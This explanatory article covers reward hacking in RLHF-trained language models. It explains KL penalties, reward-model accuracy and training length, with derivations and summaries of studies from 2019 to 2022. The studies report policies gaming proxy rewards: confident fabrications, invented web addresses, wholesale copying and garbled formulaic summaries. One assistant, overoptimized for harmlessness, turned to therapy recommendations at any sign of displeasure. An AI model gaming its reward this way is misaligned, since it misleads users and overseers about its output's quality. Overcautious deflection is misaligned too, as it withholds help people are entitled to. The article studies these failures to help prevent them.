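# How the KL penalty, the strength of the reward model and the length of training affect reward hacking in language models

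## The penalty, the reward model and the number of training steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers collect human judgements of sample responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The scores only approximate what people want. If training pushes hard enough for high scores, the language model can learn to produce responses whose high scores come from the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

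How far reward hacking goes depends largely on the number of training steps, the weight of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, and the accuracy of the reward model's scores. The right value for each depends on the others. A weak penalty may do no harm when the scores are accurate but a great deal when they are poor, and a run that would end badly can look excellent halfway through.

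### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. The procedure starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. In the supervised stage, developers train this model on prompts paired with good responses that people wrote. The resulting model follows instructions tolerably well and is the starting point for the later stages. The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* is a fixed model, usually the supervised one, against which developers measure the policy's drift.

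Next comes the reward model. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with a single number as its output in place of a next-token prediction. The Bradley-Terry model links those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

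A score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. Adding a constant to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because both depend only on differences between scores.

In one of Liu and colleagues' example comparisons, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One system answers "Jacob Zuma". The answer the rater preferred names Cyril Ramaphosa, warns that political positions change and advises checking a recent source. The loss raises the longer answer's score and lowers the shorter one's, but this pair doesn't separate correctness from length or caution. Only other pairs can do that, and where they are few, the reward model can be badly wrong.

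In the last stage, the policy learns to raise its score by reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in the early systems, samples responses from the current policy, makes those that score above a learned estimate of the expected score more likely, and makes the others less likely. It also clips each update, which removes the incentive to move any probability far from its value in the previous round. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. Both algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and the difference is usually called the *advantage* (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025).

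Developers may get the scores from a model of human choices, a language model used as a judge, or an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests for code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that all of these reduce a complicated goal to a simple signal, which leaves something to exploit. For instance, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a correct guess and a valid derivation the same mark. The score that the policy learns to raise is called the *proxy reward*, whatever its source.

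### Reward hacking and overoptimization

To study the gap between proxy and goal, experimenters need to measure the goal. The *gold reward* is a score that represents the true goal in an experiment and is not used to train the policy.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms that matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies as the true reward does,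 or if one of the two rewards is constant. No realistic reward model meets that standard. The definition therefore leaves open how much a model can be trained on a given proxy before it starts to hack it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a threshold that is easier to apply to a single run. Reward hacking has occurred if the policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. This test misses policies that get part of their score from the reward model's errors but still improve on the starting policy. Most of the experiments fit a broader definition, in which *reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors rather than by doing the task better.

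*Overoptimization* is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) popularised the term for language models and reported gold scores that rose at first and then declined. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the same test, whereas an overoptimized policy has become better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones, so scoring new prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal the problem.

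### The objective and a single step

The penalty is the standard precaution. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) for the reference policy's probability, and r(x, y) for the proxy reward. Training aims to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − beta × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its unit is the nat. A policy that always gave a response to which the reference policy assigns a probability of one in 10,000 would stand at about 9.2 nats. Beta, the KL penalty coefficient, is the price in reward of each nat.

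To estimate the penalty, one samples a response from the policy, looks up the log-probability of each token under both the policy and the reference policy, and sums the differences (Lambert, *Lecture 10*). OpenAI applied this penalty at each token when training InstructGPT, an early assistant, with the stated aim of limiting overoptimization (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The KL penalty depends on the policy's total distance from the reference policy, whereas PPO's clipping restrains each round of updates only relative to the one before, so many small rounds can still add up to a large change.

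A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in the direction

E[ ∇log π(y|x) × ( r(x, y) − beta × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) ) ]

Each response y contributes to the policy update through two factors, which are the change in parameters that would make y more likely and the reward for y after the penalty. Responses with a high net reward affect the update more. Once a response has become far more probable than it was under the reference policy, the penalty lowers its net reward in every later step. PPO and GRPO add a baseline and clipping, but the update still depends on the same two factors.

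### Where training would end

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines; *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives it in full. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. The task is to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − beta Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

on condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

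r(y) − beta × ( log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

and so log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/beta plus a constant. Call the solution q:

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by beta. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the odds shift toward the higher-reward one by a factor of 2.7 when beta is 1 and 148 when beta is 0.2. Only the ratio of reward to beta matters, which is one reason beta values are hard to compare between experiments that scale rewards differently.

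The reweighting cannot produce a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, so whole sequences have tiny probabilities but rarely zero. Almost any exploit that can be written as text is therefore possible, and the exponential factor can be large enough to offset a very low probability.

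*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/beta) is the weight of the evidence, and q is the posterior. The objective exactly equals beta × log Z − beta × KL(π ‖ q), so raising it moves the policy closer to q, and training searches for the nearest distribution to q that the network can represent. In this interpretation, beta expresses how much we trust the reward model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update and a very weak one as treating the score as absolute truth.

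Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest, which they call distribution collapse. The penalty therefore preserves variety as well as guarding against errors in the reward, and a beta that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Korbak and colleagues also concede that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing beta and does not yet explain why reward in real runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Updating on the reward also does not correct its errors, since a mistaken score shifts the policy as much as a sound one.

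All of this concerns q, the end point of training. Nobody computes q for a language model, because that would mean summing over every possible response, and PPO and GRPO only approach it step by step. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the chosen one. When the reward model is faulty, the second failure can partly offset the first, because a policy that stops well short of a bad target may be better than one that reaches it.

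### An example with three responses

The interaction is easiest to see when one can list every response. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) derives closed forms for gold reward and KL divergence in such cases, and the example below uses the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary and the policy has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a dull one with probability 0.9, a good one with probability 0.0999, and an exploit, such as a confident fabrication, with probability 0.0001. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the exploit 3. Inserting these numbers into the formula for q gives the first seven columns of the table. The last column repeats the calculation with a better reward model, which gives the exploit 1.5.

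| Beta | Dull | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) | Gold reward if the exploit scores 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.231 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.536 | 0.440 | 0.024 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.152 | 0.474 | 0.373 | 1.59 | −0.27 | 3.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.954 | 2.91 | −1.86 | 8.69 | 0.91 |
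| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 9.21 | −1.87 |

Lowering beta from 1 to 0.5 helps, because most of the probability that leaves the dull answer goes to the good one. At 0.5 the exploit is 240 times as likely as it was at the start, but still rare. Between 0.5 and 0.3 it becomes common. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the good answer over the exploit. The reward gap of 2 multiplies the exploit's odds by e^(2/beta), which is about 55 at beta 0.5 and about 22,000 at beta 0.2.

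How much the better reward model helps depends almost entirely on beta. At beta 1 it changes the gold reward by 0.003, because the penalty keeps the exploit rare whatever its score. At beta 0.2 it raises the gold reward from −1.86 to 0.91. A low beta is the best choice in the table with the better reward model but close to the worst with the weaker one. Combining a low beta with a weak reward model is harmful because the low beta magnifies differences in score, including the large, mistaken difference that the weak reward model introduces.

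Improving the reward model does not remove the problem, but it lowers the beta at which the problem appears. When the exploit scores 3, gold reward turns negative once beta falls below about 0.32; when it scores 1.5, the threshold is about 0.08. The threshold is proportional to the gap in score between the exploit and the good answer, which is four times smaller in the second case. Making the exploit rarer helps much less, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds. If the exploit scored 3 but were a thousand times rarer, the threshold would only drop from 0.32 to 0.15.

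### What the number of steps changes

The table gives end points, and a real run may stop long before its own. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) has an exact form for an idealised step that weighs reward against distance from both the reference policy and the current policy. For single responses and a learning rate η it is

next π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(beta·η) × π(y)^(1 − beta·η) × exp(η·r(y))

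Repeating this t times from the reference policy gives a result with the same form as q but with a larger beta, equal to beta / (1 − (1 − beta·η)^t). This effective beta is 1/η at t = 1 and falls towards the chosen beta as t increases.

With the poorer reward model, a beta of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, the effective beta after five steps is 0.49, the proxy reward is 0.53 and the gold reward is 0.40. After ten steps, the proxy reward has risen to 1.50 and the gold reward has fallen to −0.17. After twenty steps, they are 2.69 and −1.58. Anyone watching only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout. With the better reward model, the gold reward rises at every step and reaches 0.91, so stopping early would lose some of the gain.

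In this calculation, five training steps at beta 0.2 give exactly the same policy as full training at beta 0.49. Gao and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that the penalty's effect on gold reward was "akin to early stopping."

In training on sampled responses, the exploit at first appears about once in 10,000 responses, so most early batches will not contain it. Even with exact gradients, early updates would favor the good answer. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, its first update is proportional to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This product is 0.090 for the good answer and 0.00029 for the exploit, so the good answer's update is about 310 times as large, despite its lower reward. Training therefore tends to reinforce common improvements before rare exploits, and a healthy training curve early on is weak evidence about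 what happens later.

The last stretch of training towards the maximum reward can be extremely slow. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with a single prompt in which the starting model gives the highest-reward response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training drives that response's probability to almost nothing while average reward goes up, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. The KL penalty does not prevent this. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, beta must be of the order of ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak has no real effect until the probability has already collapsed. This is a worst case, built to prove a lower bound, and ordinary runs may behave better. The reward here is the one used in training, so if the highest-reward response is an exploit, slow convergence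 protects the gold reward, and a more efficient algorithm would remove that protection.

The speed of training also depends on the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. This variance is the spread of scores among the responses that the initial policy is likely to give. A perfectly accurate reward model that barely separates those responses can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one that separates them well. A number of steps that is safe with one reward model may therefore be too many or too few with another.

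In the three-response example, the variance at the start is 0.091 with the exploit at 3 and 0.090 with the exploit at 1.5, so the first steps would look nearly the same under either reward model. The usual test is accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It would not tell the two apart either, because it ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Both reward models wrongly rank the exploit first, but both are right on 99.9% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, since the exploit almost never appears. At beta 0.2, one leads to a gold reward of 0.91 and the other to −1.86, and the difference shows only after the policy has moved far enough to give the exploit often.

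## First measurements with human raters: summaries and chat assistants, 2019 to 2022

The earliest experiments had no gold reward to compute, so researchers had to show the text to people to find out whether a higher proxy reward meant better text. Two projects at OpenAI and one at Anthropic did this between 2019 and 2022, and their researchers formed quite different opinions of the KL penalty.

### The first penalty and its controller

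In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters compared four candidate texts at a time and picked the best.

The KL penalty was meant to preserve variety and keep the policy where the reward model's scores were valid. In the continuation tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and relevant to the passage, because raters judged only style.

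Ziegler and colleagues also tried training without the KL penalty, using a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human raters to reward positive sentiment. The policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, produced a different kind of incoherent text, so encouraging variety was not enough without keeping the policy close to a model that already wrote English.

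A fixed beta caused a practical difficulty. Runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust beta:

error = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new beta = beta × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the value the team used for sentiment, and beta is currently 0.1. If the measured KL is 13 nats, the relative error is 0.3. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, and beta rises to 0.102. At 11 nats, the error is 0.1 and beta rises only to 0.101. At 4 nats, the error of −0.6 is clipped to −0.2 and beta falls to 0.098, so the policy can drift slightly further.

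Since no update can change beta by more than 2%, one noisy measurement does little harm, but the controller is slow. Doubling beta takes 35 consecutive updates. At one update per batch of 1,024 continuations, that is about 36,000 of the run's 2 million continuations. Lambert notes that a variant in the original PPO work had already used a similar idea, doubling or halving the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. Most later work went back to a small fixed beta or dropped the penalty.

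The controller makes runs comparable, but someone still has to choose the target KL, and the controller's formula does not account for whether the reward model's scores are right. In the three-response example above, with the poorer reward model, a target of 0.5 nats would improve the gold reward, while a target of 3.5 nats would make it negative.

Two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference can differ in proxy reward because one has trained for longer. Using a smaller GPT-2 and the review classifier, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL and compared it with what PPO had reached. A significant gap remained after 2 million continuations, and longer training closed most of it.

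### What the raters rewarded

On the continuation tasks, after training with only 5,000 human comparisons, raters preferred the trained policy to the original model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. They preferred the sentiment policy to one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time. Both proxies were meant to measure positive sentiment, but the one trained on the raters' own choices matched what they wanted much more closely.

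The summarisation experiments used 60,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and these made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences, choosing it over the trained policy in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news articles.

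Copying has a real advantage because copied sentences usually stay true, and the instructions asked raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying policy's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters ranked copied text above references written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying because that check is quick. The agreement rates are consistent with this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best option out of four 61% of the time, compared with 46% for two raters and 38% for a researcher and a rater.

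OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the models matched the raters' preferences, which "did not always match our own." This is a different fault from the exploit in the three-response example. There, the reward model scored a response incorrectly, whereas here it seems to have learned the raters' preferences correctly, but the raters were rewarding the wrong thing. A more accurate model of the same raters would have rewarded copying just as much. Because the raters' judgments also served as the gold reward, their ratings alone would have made the training look successful.

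The penalty restrained these runs only weakly. The team scaled the reward so that scores of samples from the reference policy had a variance of 1, and fixed beta at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. By the formula for q, a reward one standard deviation higher multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 when beta is 0.1 and by about 300 trillion when it is 0.03. The limited number of training steps probably did more than the penalty to keep the policies near their starting point.

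A coding error showed that the KL penalty can keep text fluent without making its content good. The error reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the policy close to the reference policy and so to natural language. Because the instructions told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt.

### Varying the penalty deliberately

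OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, tested the effect of the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. The method worked much better than it had in 2019. When length was controlled for, raters scored the larger model's summaries of news articles above the human-written references, although the model had not been fine-tuned on news.

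To see how far they could optimize against the reward model, the team trained a series of policies from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, using different values of beta but the same early version of the reward model. The policies ended at distances from close to zero to roughly 250 nats from the supervised model. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

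In this design, the Bradley-Terry formula converts score differences into the share of comparisons a policy should win, which can be compared directly with the share it actually wins among human raters.

With strong penalties, the policies drifted only a little from the supervised model, and people preferred their summaries to that model's. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would prefer the policy's summaries to the references more and more often, but the actual rate fell behind the prediction and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores were anticorrelated with human preference. Even at the peak, people preferred the policy's summary to the reference less than half the time, which the team attributed to the age of the reward model.

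The overoptimized summaries still gave the rough gist of a post, but in odd, formulaic wording. One, for a 28-year-old man thinking of taking up gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane demand to change a "policy" that the post had never mentioned. Summaries of other posts used much the same phrases, including the misspelling. A KL divergence of 250 nats over a summary of about 50 tokens is 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 150 times as probable under the trained policy as under the supervised model.

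This was strong evidence, based on human ratings rather than a second model's scores, that beta can determine whether training helps or hurts, but it covered only one setting. The sweep used a single reward model, so it could not show how far a better one would have moved the peak. It also compared finished runs, so it left open whether stopping a weakly penalised run at 10 nats gives the same quality as a strongly penalised run that settles at that value.

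### An assistant with almost no penalty

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw much less need for the KL penalty, writing that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary." They trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic with a beta of 0.001. The arithmetic supports their view for their own runs, because KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, which made the penalty less than 0.1 points of reward. A score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response.

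The two findings are fairly easy to reconcile because Anthropic's policies drifted much less from their starting point. OpenAI's worst summaries came from policies about 250 nats away, on very short texts. Anthropic's responses could run to 128 tokens in the main experiments, and at that length 100 nats is less than one nat per token. A small learning rate and a limited number of samples kept Anthropic's policies close to the start, so there was little drift for the penalty to reduce. Bai and colleagues did not have people rate policies trained at different betas, so their remark provides little evidence about longer runs.

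They did find that, for much of training, the reward model's score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. They explained this by noting that KL is at its minimum, zero, when training begins, so its first-order term vanishes and it grows with the square of the change in the policy. The starting policy has not yet been optimised for this reward, so the reward can grow in direct proportion to the change. The increase in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of KL.

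The exact solution q behaves in the same way near the start. Let V be the variance of the scores that the reference policy's responses receive. While V is small compared with beta squared, and for normally distributed scores at any beta, the gain in average reward is about V/beta and the KL divergence about V/(2 × beta²). Eliminating beta gives

gain in reward ≈ √(2 × V × KL)

Each further point of gain requires more drift than the last. If V is 1, a gain of 2 points takes 2 nats of drift and a gain of 4 points takes 8.

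Bai and colleagues also found that the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the same reward model trained and scored them. They suggested that a small policy's run might therefore predict the reward of a larger one. However, the line gives little warning of reward hacking, because both the line and the formula concern proxy reward, and V includes spurious differences in score as well as real ones. A reward model with large errors could produce a steeper line than an accurate one.

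### Splitting the preference data

Bai and colleagues looked for exploitation without hiring raters for every policy. They split about 140,000 human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained the policy with rewards from one model and used the other, like a held-out test set, only to score the results.

The two reward models' scores agreed closely at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other did. The policy had begun to earn reward from peculiarities of the half of the data used to train that reward model. This happened with policies of every size tested.

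The second score can still be rising when a gap opens between the two, so a gap alone is not overoptimization in the sense used here. The test can also miss exploitation. Both reward models learned from the same pool of raters judging similar conversations, and Bai and colleagues warn that the two may share failures. For example, raters often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Both halves of the data would contain that mistake, and a policy that learned to invent addresses would score well with both reward models. The 150,000 figure is therefore better read as the point by which some exploitation had begun than as a safe limit, and it comes from responses of at most 32 tokens.

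Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. They trained reward models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and trained each policy twice, once against the largest reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. Training against the smaller reward models eventually gave poor results, as scored by the largest one. Since the policies were the same size in both sets of runs, this is fair evidence that a small reward model stops being a reliable training signal sooner. The study doesn't report a separate sample count for each size, so it doesn't show how much sooner.

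Their other evidence is less direct. After 200,000 samples, larger reward models used for checking separated good policies from bad ones more clearly. That is useful, but it doesn't show that larger reward models are harder to exploit when a policy trains against them.

In their fit for helpfulness, doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy about as much as making the model 4.4 times larger. Splitting the data therefore made both reward models less accurate, and one trained on all of it might have stayed reliable for longer during training.

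### Human verdicts on the assistants

Bai and colleagues went back to human raters to evaluate their final assistants. The raters chatted with two snapshots of a policy at once and chose between their replies at every turn. The policies improved substantially over training, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted.

Reward hacking explained only part of the discrepancy. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while in the human test the snapshots wrote the whole conversation. When the team scored the raters' conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Score gaps may also not be additive. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, people may favour A over C less strongly than a gap of 4 implies.

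The reward model also judged better responses less accurately. The final version picked the response that people preferred in 74% of comparisons between outputs of the earliest models, 70% between outputs chosen by best-of-n selection (sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest score), and 67% between outputs of the trained policies. Training therefore moved the policies towards responses that the reward model was less able to judge. To address this, the team collected new comparisons from the latest policies every week or so and retrained. In a controlled test with datasets of equal size, raters clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture of old and new comparisons.

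An earlier assistant recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that it was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably undertrained for helpfulness. No single setting would have fixed this, because stopping earlier or raising beta would have limited optimization for both. They partly reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

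### The cost of asking people

None of these projects varied beta, the reward model and the length of training together, largely because human judgements were expensive. To compare two summarisers, Ziegler and colleagues collected 3,072 judgements, three for each of 1,024 articles. Even a grid of five betas, five reward models and five stopping points has 125 policies. Comparing each policy with a common baseline at the same rate would take 384,000 judgements, more than six times the number of labels behind their largest reward model, and would still cover only one random seed. They warned that a difference between two of their training methods might be largely noise, because repeating runs with human raters was expensive.

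Human ratings were also noisy, a problem that more money would not have removed. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63% of choices between two responses, where guessing would give 50%, and the pool of raters changed during the project. Small effects of beta or reward model size would have been hard to detect with that much disagreement. Gao and colleagues avoided both the cost and the noise by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

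## Reward models trained on a known true reward: the 2022 scaling laws

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they could score policies at many points in many runs and fit curves to the results. They varied the size of the proxy reward model, the amount of data used to train it, the size of the policy, the length of training and beta, mostly one at a time and all in the same setting.

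### The gold reward model

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons. The prompts, a broad mix of written instructions, came from the same project. The team made its starting policies by fine-tuning GPT-3 models on the project's human demonstrations. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The team held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

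Gao and colleagues then optimized the policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy's score. The gold model scored the results but did not influence them. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

The design makes the problem easier than the real one in some ways. The labels contain no noise, unlike those of human raters, and the proxies share an architecture with the gold model, so they may share some of its errors. The gold model is also only a proxy for human judgment. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave the correct answer, "A sponge", a score of 0.48 and a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles 0.55. The design treats such errors as the truth. Gao and colleagues list the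 mismatch between labels and human intent as the main thing their experiments don't capture.

### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

The researchers optimized against the proxy reward models with PPO and with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses and involves no training. Increasing n strengthens the optimization, much as adding training steps does in PPO.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference policy even though no parameter changes, because picking winners changes the distribution of outputs. To calculate it, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n responses do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the winner's u is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of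 that density over winners:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of log u over winners is −1/n. The result is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the study.

The derivation of the KL formula for best-of-n assumes that no response comes up twice. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If the reference policy has two equally likely responses, best-of-n can do no more than pick the better one every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. For n = 1,000, it is negligible if no response has a probability above one in 100 million, which is plausible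 for long answers but not for a two-word answer to a riddle. At large n, the formula may therefore overstate how far best-of-n drifts from the reference policy.

### The fitted curves

Because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, Gao and colleagues plotted rewards against its square root, d = √KL. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b·log d)

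The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Neither is related to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, a is the rate at which gold reward rises with drift, and b is the rate at which that gain declines as drift increases.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the reinforcement learning formula. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they also fitted the early part of each curve and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula must also fail near d = 0, where log d tends to minus infinity and the slope becomes infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but made the extrapolations substantially worse. The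 proxy reward was harder to model than the gold reward, and they found no satisfactory formula for it.

Each curve has a peak. For best-of-n, the slope a − 2b·d is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, differentiating a·d − b·d·log d gives

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

At the peak, log d is a/b − 1, so the bracket in the formula reduces to b and the gold reward is b × exp(a/b − 1). The gold reward returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), where d is e times its value at the peak and the KL is about 7.4 times its value there.

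Because b is in an exponent, small reductions in it have a large effect. As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.5 and that b is 0.20 for one reward model and 0.15 for a stronger one.

| KL (nats) | Gold reward, b = 0.20 | Gold reward, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.23 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.55 |
| 200 | −0.42 | 1.45 |
| 400 | −1.98 | 1.01 |

With the weaker reward model, gold reward peaks at 0.90, at 20 nats. A stronger reward model that cuts b by a quarter raises the peak to 1.55 and moves it to 106 nats. About half of that gain is available at 20 nats, so a developer who improves the reward model but keeps the old limit on drift gives up the other half. Training to 106 nats with the weaker reward model would lose more, leaving the policy with less than half of its best gold reward.

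The exact choice also matters less with the stronger reward model. Between 50 and 200 nats, its curve stays within 0.1 of its peak, while the weaker model's falls from 0.77 to below zero.

### Training steps

Without a penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This would be expected if successive updates mostly push the policy in the same direction, because the policy's displacement then grows steadily and KL grows with the square of that displacement. If the updates pointed in random directions, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

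If d is proportional to the number of training steps, the formula for reinforcement learning describes how gold reward changes during a run. Gold reward returns to its starting value after e (about 2.7) times as many steps as it took to peak. A run three times as long as ideal would therefore end with gold reward lower than before training, while proxy reward was still rising. In the example above, gold reward would take about 2.3 times as many steps to peak with the stronger reward model as with the weaker one, if d grows at the same rate in both runs.

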